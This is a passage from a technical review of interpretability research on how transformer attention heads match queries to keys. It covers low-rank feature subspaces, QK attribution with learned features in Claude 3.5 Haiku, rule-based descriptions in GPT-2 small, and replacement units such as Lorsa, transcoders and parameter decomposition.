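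This is strong causal evidence at the same scale as Chinchilla, but Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced entire queries, so their results don't show how many dimensions a category needs. Lee and colleagues looked for the smaller subspaces, and also examined heads that retrieve information from lists such as "the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z". When a prompt asks where the jam is, a model can find the box by the jam's position in the list or by the word "jam" itself. The table gives the contrast for each feature and the rank the researchers found.

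| Feature | Matched key | Unmatched key | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | An item of the requested category | An item of another category | 1 for each category |
| Order | The box in the same place as the requested object | A box in another place | Usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity | The box that holds the requested object | The same box in a copy of the prompt with another object | Usually 9 or 10 |

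The rank of 1 for categories is close to automatic. Every query in the average for "fruit" comes from a prompt that asks for fruit. Unless the queries and keys also vary together, ΔC is the outer product of the average query and the difference between two average keys, which always has rank 1. The more informative findings are that the five categories the researchers used (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) formed separate clusters and that the queries for each category lined up with its keys.

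The result for order is more surprising because two or three dimensions held nearly all of the variance, though distinguishing the nine box positions in the prompts could take up to eight. This is better evidence of a low-dimensional feature than the Chinchilla result, where four letters took three dimensions. Identity takes more dimensions, as we might expect given how many objects a prompt could mention, but still fewer than a tenth of a head's 128. Its estimated rank levelled off as the researchers used more objects.

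They then swapped parts of the keys, as in the toy task. Swapping the five category dimensions moved some but not all of the attention from items of the requested category to items of another, so these heads must also use other information. For the boxes, swapping either order or identity moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The order subspace also worked for objects that the researchers hadn't used to find it. Random subspaces had much weaker effects in both experiments, but they are a weak control. Five random dimensions out of 128 contain only about 4% of a key's squared length on average, so swapping them hardly changes the key. A fairer control would swap directions along which the keys vary just as much but which are unrelated to the feature.

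### Dividing up an attention score

Scores are linear in the query, so the subspaces can also be used to split a score into parts. Lee and colleagues first project the query onto the order subspace, which gives q_order. They project what remains onto the identity subspace, which gives q_identity, and call the rest q_rest. The score for token j is then

(q_order · k_j + q_identity · k_j + q_rest · k_j) / √d_head

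If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards order, because the researchers remove that first.

In their example sentence, identity contributed more than order, although this may be partly because its subspace is larger. Some of the order part's score went to box B and some of the identity part's score went to box A. Both boxes were wrong, and the attention pattern alone could hide these small errors. A sizeable remainder was left unexplained, but its size doesn't tell us how important it is, since any part that is the same for every token cancels in the softmax. It would be more useful to measure how much of the *differences* between scores each subspace explains, averaged over many prompts.

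### Variance or contrast

Both studies apply SVD to activations, but they differ in what they compare. Lieberum and colleagues compared each query and key with the average, found the main directions, and then interpreted them. They needed to know that the heads choose between letters, but they didn't have to specify a feature in advance. Lee and colleagues do have to specify one, which they describe as a limitation, and any feature they don't think of stays in the remainder.

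In return, their method can find features that account for little of the variance, and it measures how many dimensions each one occupies. As a check, Lee and colleagues applied ordinary principal component analysis to the heads that retrieve boxes, which is close to what Lieberum and colleagues did. Order appeared in the first few directions, but the analysis didn't show its rank or where identity was. Contrasts might also help resolve the ambiguity in Chinchilla. On prompts with shuffled labels, one could compare keys with the same letter at different places in the list, then keys at the same place with different letters.

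The causal evidence from Chinchilla goes further because Lieberum and colleagues measured their subspace's effect on the model's answer, while Lee and colleagues measured only where the head attended. A large shift in one head's attention may leave the answer unchanged if other heads compensate. However, Lee and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so their interventions give more specific evidence about what each subspace represents.

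A researcher still has to suspect that each new feature exists and write suitable prompts for it. One alternative is to learn a dictionary of features first and then express attention scores in terms of those features. A 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses this method, including for a head that selects answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

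## Explaining attention with learned features

With a dictionary of features, a researcher doesn't need to guess in advance what a head responds to. The QK and OV matrices are defined as in the 2021 analysis, but they now act on features instead of tokens or singular vectors. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published.

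They wanted to fill a gap in attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had introduced a few months earlier in *Circuit Tracing*. An attribution graph shows which features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt, but it treats the attention patterns as fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs are "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind, and that the older analysis of induction heads did better.

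### An attention score as a sum over feature pairs

An SAE expresses the residual stream at position i as

x_i = Σ_a f_a(i) d_a + c + e_i

where f_a(i) is the strength of feature a at position i, d_a is the feature's direction, c is a constant vector, and e_i is the error, the part of x_i that the SAE fails to reproduce. Most of the strengths are zero. Substituting this into the score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j and multiplying out gives

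score = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) d_aᵀ W_QK d_b + terms that involve c or e

Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the attending position with one at the attended position, and the researchers rank the terms by size. Together with the constant and error terms, they add up exactly to the score if normalisation is treated as a fixed scaling. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already decomposed scores this way in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello.

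The factor d_aᵀ W_QK d_b depends only on the weights and the dictionary, so researchers can compute it once for each pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) arranges these factors in a matrix and treats each one as a potential contribution to an attention score, which becomes an actual contribution when the text activates both features. The matrix can have millions of rows, and the features needn't be at right angles, so it avoids two of the main problems with singular vectors. Its rank is still at most d_head, because every entry is computed using the same W_QK, whose rank is at most d_head.

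A similar calculation works for the OV matrix. If the head attends from position i to position j with weight A_ij, feature s at position j adds A_ij f_s(j) d_tᵀ W_OV d_s along the direction of feature t at position i. Kamath and colleagues use this to find the heads that carry each link in an attribution graph. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer so that each link between two features crosses only one attention layer, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. With 32 heads per layer, a link across three layers has 33³ possible routes, or about 36,000, since it can go through any head or skip the layer. The drawback is that links through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

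### What the matches look like in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the last token. Two kinds of match raise their attention scores, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers tested the second by scaling down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in the keys of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

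That is good causal evidence, though the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get it. They suspect they needed so many because of backup heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many interventions.

The first half of the induction mechanism also looked different from the standard version in small models, where the corresponding head attends mainly to the previous token. The heads that carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally" had high attention scores because a "first name" feature in the query matched a "title preceding name" feature in the key. Position must matter too, since a text could contain several names with titles, but Kamath and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

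A slightly longer prompt gives direct evidence about rank. When "Aunt Mary" appears again after "Aunt Mary Sue", the model predicts "Sue". In the heads responsible, "Mary" in the query matches "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of aunt/uncle" in the query matches the same feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak. Suppose the two matches contribute 6 and 1 to the attention score and the cross terms contribute 0. A rank-1 QK matrix couldn't produce this 2×2 table of contributions, because the product of the cross terms would have to equal 6 × 1. Kamath and colleagues therefore say the table has rank at least 2, and call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. For example, the constant term in the query also interacts with name features in the key, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

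For multiple-choice questions, the crucial key-side feature is "correct answer". When the prompt asks in what year the Second World War ended, this feature is active on the tokens of "1945", and the relevant heads attend there, much as one of the Chinchilla heads attends to the text of the right answer. The constant term alone makes these heads attend more to correct answers, and query features for answering a multiple-choice question strengthen this effect. The researchers supported this account by weakening "correct answer" on the right option and adding it to a wrong one. They couldn't determine why the feature was active on "1945", because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

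The antonym example uses the French for "the opposite of small". Weakening the "opposite" features in the queries made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead of "large", and weakening "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports consistent results from a model trained further to make its attention sparse. In that model, five late-layer attention components carried 80% of the attribution from "large" features to the answer "small".

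Some heads detect whether a statement is plausible. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, "No". One kind of head attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another kind does so when they clash. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both kinds of head reduced the attention of the first kind, increased that of the second, and changed the answer to "No". The same heads seem to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

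This difference is visible without a dictionary, because the eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive in the heads that respond to a fit and mostly negative in the heads that respond to a clash. A positive eigenvalue means that the score rises when the query and the key have components of the same sign along some direction, so checking the signs of the eigenvalues is the QK counterpart of the 2021 test for copying. The weights alone are enough to identify the general kind of operation, but the features are needed to tell that it concerns bananas and colours.

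Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores, not attention itself. Because softmax normalizes across tokens, a full explanation of why a head attended to one token would include why it didn't attend to the others. Their method provides the scores at all positions, but someone has to search them by hand for the important negative terms. Their formula leaves out rotary encodings. They also warn that they name each head for its role on one prompt and don't expect that to be its only role.

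### The same heads on ordinary text

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for seeing what heads do elsewhere. It combines QK and OV attributions with examples from a broad range of text, and shows where a head attends in those examples and which pairs of tokens it attends between most. The features come from a dictionary of 10 million. The paper describes four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and two of the heads had appeared in earlier studies of a single task.

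Induction heads were the easiest to explain. In early layers, they often match literal tokens, as in the small models, while in middle layers they match more loosely. In a poem, one head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query-side feature is an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature is a line break after an "ee" sound. As in an ordinary induction head, the OV side copies the line break it attends to. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, relatives such as aunt and uncle, or items in the same place in two lists.

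The 2021 division of a head into two matrices still works well here, because only the QK side changes when matching goes from literal to loose. But the usual behavioural score for induction heads counts only repeated tokens, so it misses the loose matches. Matching a limited set of sounds could take fewer dimensions than matching every token in the vocabulary, although Luger and colleagues didn't measure this.

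#### A head with three jobs

One early-layer head was known to help the model track the width of a line of text. It attends from a line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also does two unrelated things on ordinary text.

- The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from the second token to the first.
- It also attends from the later parts of long words to earlier ones, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

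The researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where its output was largest, and applied principal component analysis, which is SVD after subtracting the average. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the first few components of the queries, the keys and the outputs. Together, these behaviours account for most of the examples the researchers saw.

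This is probably the best case for low-dimensional analysis in a production model. It supports the idea that a polysemantic head can keep its behaviours in different directions, where later layers can separate them. An MLP neuron can't do this because it writes along only one direction. But the plot doesn't show how many dimensions each behaviour needs. Two dimensions are always enough to separate the centres of three clusters, even if each behaviour uses twenty, just as three were enough for Chinchilla's four letters. Luger and colleagues treat the method only as a source of hypotheses. Behaviours can separate along high-variance directions that don't affect the attention score, or only along directions that the first few components leave out.

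A head's behaviours are also easier to understand than to predict. On individual examples, QK attribution paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, which suggested that the head would attend in this way for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. Neither the clusters nor the attributions had indicated that attention would be weaker from 1987 to 1999.

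#### A head with no clusters

The answer selection head from the multiple-choice experiment was harder to interpret. None of the ordinary texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, so the task that led researchers to it was a small part of what it does. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, and principal component analysis did not show whether it had one behaviour or many.

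QK and OV attributions were more useful. The head always copied content from the attended token (OV), and it matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content (QK). It did this in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, and dialogue between two speakers, with different features active in each case.

The researchers then multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up close to it. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the key matrix had brought them together. The same happened on the query side. For the previous head's year behaviour, by contrast, the closest matches were all about years.

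Luger and colleagues guess that the answer selection head has a single general behaviour, which may need many dimensions. They aren't fully convinced, since they examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test. Their findings are also consistent with a simpler explanation, in which the key matrix maps many kinds of relevant content to nearly the same direction, so the match itself might take only a few dimensions. The query feature for multiple choice never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment, so we can't tell from ordinary text whether the head would match them. Patching the head's query from a multiple-choice prompt into a sentiment prompt could test this.

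#### A head that favours the odd one out

The last head mostly attends between places, people and sports teams. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi instead of Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. To test this pattern, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in one country, although one wasn't. In 98% of these sentences, the name of the country attended more to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with the 20% expected from picking a city at random.

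The geometry of the head explains the result. The researchers took its query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. The cosine averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, the average cosine between countries and their own cities was 0.17, so the QK matrix turns a positive similarity into a negative one.

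This small, well-defined behaviour probably needs more than two or three dimensions. In three dimensions, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.58, positive or negative, which would make many countries attract or suppress each other's cities. Luger and colleagues didn't count the dimensions, but they found values near zero, as expected if the countries were spread over many dimensions.

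The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others contained places from a single region, with no odd one out. In one puzzling case, the head put 87% of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in a remark about having a laugh. The strongest interaction in the QK attribution was between an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a".

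This is an example of K-composition in a production model, the kind of link that Merullo and colleagues couldn't find between single components in GPT-2 small. Inspecting the tokens would not have revealed it. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, also far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries can't be the only reason "Ivory" attended so strongly.

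Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found part of what this head does with places. If they had used only the sentences about cities, they could have reported a 98% success rate and a clean geometric mechanism. They say that a head's behaviour on all text seldom matches what a narrow task suggests. The subspaces that researchers found with IOI sentences or lists of boxes may well be real and still describe only a small part of what those heads do.

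### Tables of features without running the model

Because d_aᵀ W_QK d_b doesn't depend on the text, one could try to interpret a head from a table of this value for every pair of features, as Elhage and colleagues did with tokens. An informal experiment did this for two heads in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, with short labels written by GPT-4o. The calculation left out the MLP layer and the rotary encodings.

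Some entries on the OV side made sense. In one head, features for scientific studies promoted features for completed actions, which fits the way people write up research. But the strongest link in that head was from a feature for the word "little" to one for mathematical equations. On the QK side, many of the largest entries paired a feature with itself, and others formed groups of four. These are the values for two features in another head.

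| | Key: legal terms | Key: structured data |
|---|---|---|
| Query: legal terms | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| Query: structured data | −0.33 | 0.32 |

The table is almost exactly rank 1, with more than 99.99% of its variance in the first singular component. A single direction in the head, with legal terms at one end and structured data at the other, would produce almost the same four numbers. A long list of feature pairs can therefore make a head look more complicated than it is, and applying SVD to the table would remove some of the repetition. The labels might also be wrong or too coarse, and the experiment didn't measure how well the tables predict attention.

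### From feature pairs to rules

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) measured how well feature pairs predict what each attention head in GPT-2 small does. They trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on each head's output and used an existing dictionary of 24,576 features for the input. They wanted to find rules that apply to any text and describe when each output feature is active.

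The simplest rule is a skip-trigram with features in place of tokens. For example, one feature in the first layer is active at "then" when "If" occurs earlier. To find such rules, the researchers had to narrow down the 24,576² (about 604 million) possible pairs of input features.

1. For a given output feature, they took the 100 key features that promote it most through the OV side.
2. For each of these, they took the 100 query features with the largest d_aᵀ W_QK d_b, which left 10,000 pairs.
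3. They ranked these pairs, either by their weights or by a gradient that estimates each pair's effect on the output feature.

Friedman and colleagues then predicted that the output feature would be active whenever a text contained one of the top-ranked pairs. They report that around 100 such rules describe a majority of features well. Ranking by gradients found more of the cases where a feature was active, with fewer rules, but gave more false alarms. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the predictions for them were less accurate.

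The test was fairly lenient. The positive examples were the texts on which a feature was most active, and the negative examples were random texts on which it was inactive. A rule that is too broad can still do well, since random texts rarely resemble the positive examples. The researchers also scored only whether a feature was active, not how strongly. Even so, 100 rules for each of 2,048 features would come to about 200,000 for one head, whose QK and OV matrices have only 64 singular components each. An individual rule is easier to read than a component, but there are too many rules for a person to keep in mind.

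Friedman and colleagues also found two kinds of behaviour that a list of such rules can't express. The first is an absence rule. For example, one feature is active at "com" when "://" occurs earlier, as in a web address, unless "twitter" also occurs and draws attention away from "://". This is the softmax competition that Kamath and colleagues couldn't detect automatically. Friedman and colleagues found a possible distractor for most of the features they examined, and even in the first layer for over a quarter. Distractors appeared in 5–25% of the texts that matched a rule. Adding distracting words lowered the activation of first-layer features, which confirms the effect is causal.

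Counting rules are the other exception. One feature in the first layer is more active when "games" occurs several times, so the head must combine attention to several tokens. QK attribution is computed for one pair of positions at a time, so it would miss this.

The rules also assume that the feature that attracts attention is the one whose content the head moves. But a head might attend to the previous token because of its position and then copy the fact that the token is an adjective. The rules treat one pair of features as enough to explain the attention score, even though other features at the same two tokens may raise or lower it.

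### Dictionaries, pairs and people's time

Feature-based explanations need a dictionary, and training one for a large model takes a lot of compute. Singular vectors require only the weights, and the contrasts of Lee and colleagues require only suitable prompts. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but errors in the dictionaries still hid parts of some computations. They also found no single feature for predicting the word "during". Each candidate was active on only some of the 12 prompts they tried, and larger dictionaries produced narrower features. The list of feature pairs for a head therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

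The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. With about a hundred features active at each position, as in Ameisen and colleagues' dictionaries, every score in every head has around 10,000 possible terms. A table of all pairs in a dictionary of 10 million features would have 10¹⁴ entries per head. A few terms may be much larger than the rest. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which uses a type of dictionary whose features can span several layers, found that the interactions were quite sparse. In one example, a single pair was much stronger than all the others. Sparse terms are quick to read, but they explain only one score in one text. Readers can easily generalise too far from them, as the head that stopped at 1986 shows.

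Computing the attributions is now easier than explaining what the heads do. By June 2026, Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models, had pages for over 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). Each page provides material for an explanation, but a person or another model still has to write the explanation and test it on text that wasn't used to write it.

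## Replacing heads with simpler learned units

A separate page for every head is useful only if heads are the right units to explain, and they may not be. Some heads are polysemantic, like the line-width head, which also handles years and long words. A model may also spread one behaviour over several heads so that no single head shows it clearly, which is called attention superposition. Researchers have therefore tried to replace heads with simpler learned units, usually by making part of each unit very low-rank.

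### When a head is the wrong unit

A head can be polysemantic without any superposition, because its different behaviours can use different directions. Splitting such a head into smaller heads would solve the problem, but Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head is of this kind.

With superposition, someone interpreting the model also has to combine pieces of different heads. Suppose two heads each write half of a signal that later layers use to predict a surname, and each mostly does other things. The texts that activate either head most strongly won't involve surnames, so someone could study both heads carefully and never notice the behaviour.

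*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that real models do this. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also copy words and complete acronyms. An attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them. Several heads often contribute to a single feature of a layer's output. Other researchers had also packed five attention behaviours into two heads in a toy model.

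This evidence for superposition is weaker than it looks. Successor heads are an example of polysemanticity, and heads can be hard to interpret for many reasons. The toy model shows only that superposition is possible. The shared features are more relevant, but heads can cooperate even when a layer has enough heads for all its computations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reserve the term "superposition" for layers that carry out more computations than they have heads. Finding one behaviour in several heads doesn't establish that a layer meets this definition.

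### A wider layer of simpler heads

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described several attempts to find better units than attention heads. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like something a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

Their first attempt was a replacement layer, with many more heads than the original. They trained it to produce the same output as the original layer from the same input, and hoped that each new head would be a single unit. To keep the heads simple, they added a penalty for each one:

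(‖W_QK‖_* × ‖W_OV‖_*)^β, with β between ½ and 1

The nuclear norm ‖W‖_* is the sum of the singular values of the matrix W. An example with β = 0.75 and every singular value equal to 1 shows what the penalty does.

- *Sixteen unrelated skip-trigrams* each need one QK component and one OV component. If one head holds them all, both norms are 16 and the penalty is (16 × 16)^0.75 = 64. Sixteen separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, or 16 in total, so it is cheaper to separate them.
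- *An induction head* with 16 QK components and 16 OV components also has a penalty of 64. But dividing its OV matrix among 16 heads would require each to have the whole QK matrix. Each would have a penalty of 16^0.75 = 8, or 128 in total, so it is cheaper to keep the head together.

The penalty therefore lets each behaviour have as many dimensions as it needs, rather than forcing every unit to have rank 1. Penalising the squared entries of W_Q and W_K takes little compute and has the same effect on the nuclear norm, for the same reason that weight decay lowers the rank of attention matrices.

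Some heads in the trained layer implemented particular skip-trigrams and others seemed to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues mainly blame the training set-up, which had many adjustable parts and no clear measure of success. They still think the approach could work, though not easily. They don't report the layer's reconstruction error, so it's hard to tell how close they came to succeeding.

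### Multitoken transcoders

They then tried the easier problem of keeping the model's attention patterns and learning only what information moves along them. A multitoken transcoder has many features, each of which works in three steps.

1. An encoder gives the feature a strength e_f(j) at every source position j.
2. The feature has a weight ℓ_fh for each head h. These weights combine the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for the feature, Σ_h ℓ_fh Aʰ_ij.
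3. The strengths move along this pattern, and the feature writes the result to position i along a single direction.

Each feature's OV side therefore has rank 1, and there is no QK side to learn. The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to items that break a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction.

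To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The team treats this as moderate evidence for superposition. Features that can mix heads should have some advantage, because they can do everything one-head features can and also subtract one head's pattern from another's. But the gap is large enough to suggest that single heads are a poor basis for describing what attention moves.

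They also compared transcoders with features from an ordinary SAE, moved through a single head. The SAE features were much harder to interpret when they trained the two parts together, and the reconstruction was usually either no better or substantially worse. This suggests that what a unit moves is linked to where it attends. If so, dictionaries trained only on the residual stream, like those used for QK attribution, may not contain the natural units of attention.

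The experiments also give some indication of how many dimensions a behaviour moves. Each transcoder feature writes to only one dimension, so a behaviour that moves many should appear as a cluster of features with similar head weights. The researchers expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Instead, cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no sign of two separate groups. But cluster size is only a rough guide to rank, because 100 features can lie in a ten-dimensional space, and unrelated behaviours may happen to use the same heads.

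Some behaviours may also extend over several layers. An SAE trained jointly on the values of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence for behaviours that extend across layers. But both layers read from the same residual stream, so their values could contain much of the same information even if their heads used it for unrelated things.

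### Features of the whole layer's output

A simpler option is to train an SAE on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. This gives readable features, including some for induction, and requires only one position's activations at a time. But the features don't belong to particular heads and can't explain why the model attended where it did. Jermyn and colleagues found them only moderately useful in attribution graphs, where they were often easy to guess from the rest of the graph.

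Many features in these SAEs also never activate, and low rank seems to be a major cause. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that the output of an attention layer has an effective rank of about 60% of d_model, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. An SAE's features normally start as random directions, many of which lie largely outside the space the layer uses. Starting them inside that space, together with a different optimiser, reduced the share of dead features from 87% to under 1% in an SAE with a million features for Llama 3.1 8B. The space is still large, since in a middle layer of this model it took 39% of the dimensions, or about 1,600, to recover 99% of the loss caused by removing the attention output.

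### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues returned to the idea of a replacement layer, but fixed the OV rank at 1. In their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), each head reads one direction, w_v, and writes one direction, w_o. Its strength at position i is

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

and it adds z_i w_o to the output. Only the heads with the largest strengths stay active at each token.

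| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Maximum rank of each QK matrix | 64 | 128 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |

The name Lorsa is slightly misleading because only the OV side is low-rank. He and colleagues would have preferred rank-1 QK matrices too, but performance dropped significantly as they reduced the QK dimension, especially below the original d_head. So they kept the full dimension and made groups of 64 or 128 heads share one QK matrix. Such a group is almost an ordinary head with only a few of its OV dimensions active at a time. A Lorsa layer therefore resembles a layer with eight times as many ordinary heads, each divided into single output directions.

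The researchers compared automated explanations of Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia-160M. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. So Lorsa heads are about as interpretable as SAE features, and have the advantage that one can inspect which tokens each head attends to. They reported no such comparison for the Llama model.

Lorsa also recovered many known kinds of head in Pythia-160M, including successor heads, name movers and heads that suppress copying. One unit does induction only for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two original heads. Other units do induction for last names or abbreviations. About a quarter of all units draw on several original heads.

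In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found units for arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three of them bring information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so a clear description of any one unit explains little of the calculation.

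Most Lorsa heads never activate, and He and colleagues worry that heads with a shared QK matrix can't really be understood separately. Their early attempts to find Q- or K-composition between Lorsa heads failed. The reconstruction can also be quite incomplete. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies Lorsa and transcoders to a chess model. The replacement layers all explain more than 60% of the variance, but Lorsa does less well in the middle layers.

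### Rank-1 matching

None of these units explains *why* a model attends where it does in terms simpler than a full QK matrix. Jermyn and colleagues tried to do this with a method they call QK diagonalisation. One encoder turns a head's query into query-side features, and another turns its key into the same number of key-side features. Each query-side feature interacts only with its partner on the key side:

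score_ij ≈ Σ_f a_f(q_i) b_f(k_j)

In the rank-1 version, a_f and b_f are single numbers. The SVD already has this form and reproduces the scores exactly with d_head terms, so learned features are an improvement only if far fewer than d_head of them are active at a time.

The researchers struggled to get the normalised error in the attention pattern down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features far below d_head. In almost every variation, around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others were available. In experiments on several heads at once, the remaining features mostly cancelled out. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a reasonable number of rank-1 features can't reproduce attention patterns, although they don't rule out a problem with training. They have moved on to features with several dimensions.

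This need not contradict sparse attention decomposition, where a few singular components were typically enough to account for one token's score at a time, in one kind of sentence. QK diagonalisation faces a much harder test because it has to reproduce whole attention patterns on ordinary text.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights instead of training a substitute for its layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts, u_c v_cᵀ. These resemble singular components, but there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions, and they needn't be orthogonal. They are learned according to how they affect the model's output.

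For each token, a second network estimates every part's causal importance, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalizes changes in the model's output. A part with importance 1 stays at full strength, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Another penalty keeps the number of important parts small.

Without the random strengths, the method could learn a separate part for every training text and switch off all the others, which would reproduce the outputs perfectly without explaining anything. Random strengths prevent this because the irrelevant parts would keep switching on and spoil the output. VPD, a version by Bushnaq and colleagues, makes the test stricter by also searching for the most damaging strengths.

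Early results on attention came from very small models. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a two-layer attention-only model to find a special marker token and copy the token after it. Each query, key and value matrix needed only one rank-1 part, except the second layer's value matrix, which needed 11, apparently because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The matching is rank-1 because the same marker always triggers the copying in this task, whereas a normal induction head has to match whatever token comes up.

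*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) allows subnetworks of higher rank. It splits an attention block in a model with 8 million parameters into 100 subnetworks, most of which seemed to detect something recognisable, such as word pairs or points of grammar. The reconstruction error was 40%.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six heads of dimension 128 per layer. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and 205 of them were active at a typical token. These are the counts for the attention matrices in layer 1, the second layer.

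| Matrix | Parts in use | Maximum rank |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 15 | 768 |
| Keys | 48 | 768 |
| Values | 226 | 768 |
| Output | 97 | 768 |

If these counts are right, the queries of all six heads together depend mainly on 15 directions of the residual stream. This is unusually direct evidence of low-dimensional matching, and it comes from ordinary text instead of templates. It also agrees with the finding that keys compress further than values. But layer 1 has by far the fewest parts of the four layers. Keeping only the parts with nonzero importance at each token also raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, so the discarded parts evidently do something. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

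#### Parts that span several heads

A part of a query matrix can affect every head in the layer, so the method doesn't assume that heads are separate units. The clearest example is attention to the previous token. One query part and one key part are active at nearly every token, so the rotary encodings make their interaction depend mostly on the distance between tokens. This interaction favours recent tokens in several heads. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them, while ablating any other query part made no visible difference.

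The same query part also interacts with a key part that responds to punctuation and line breaks, over distances that vary from head to head. Another query part is active at verbs such as "is" and "seems" and matches key parts for "it" and "there". This match is strongest in one head and weaker in a second, and it often makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

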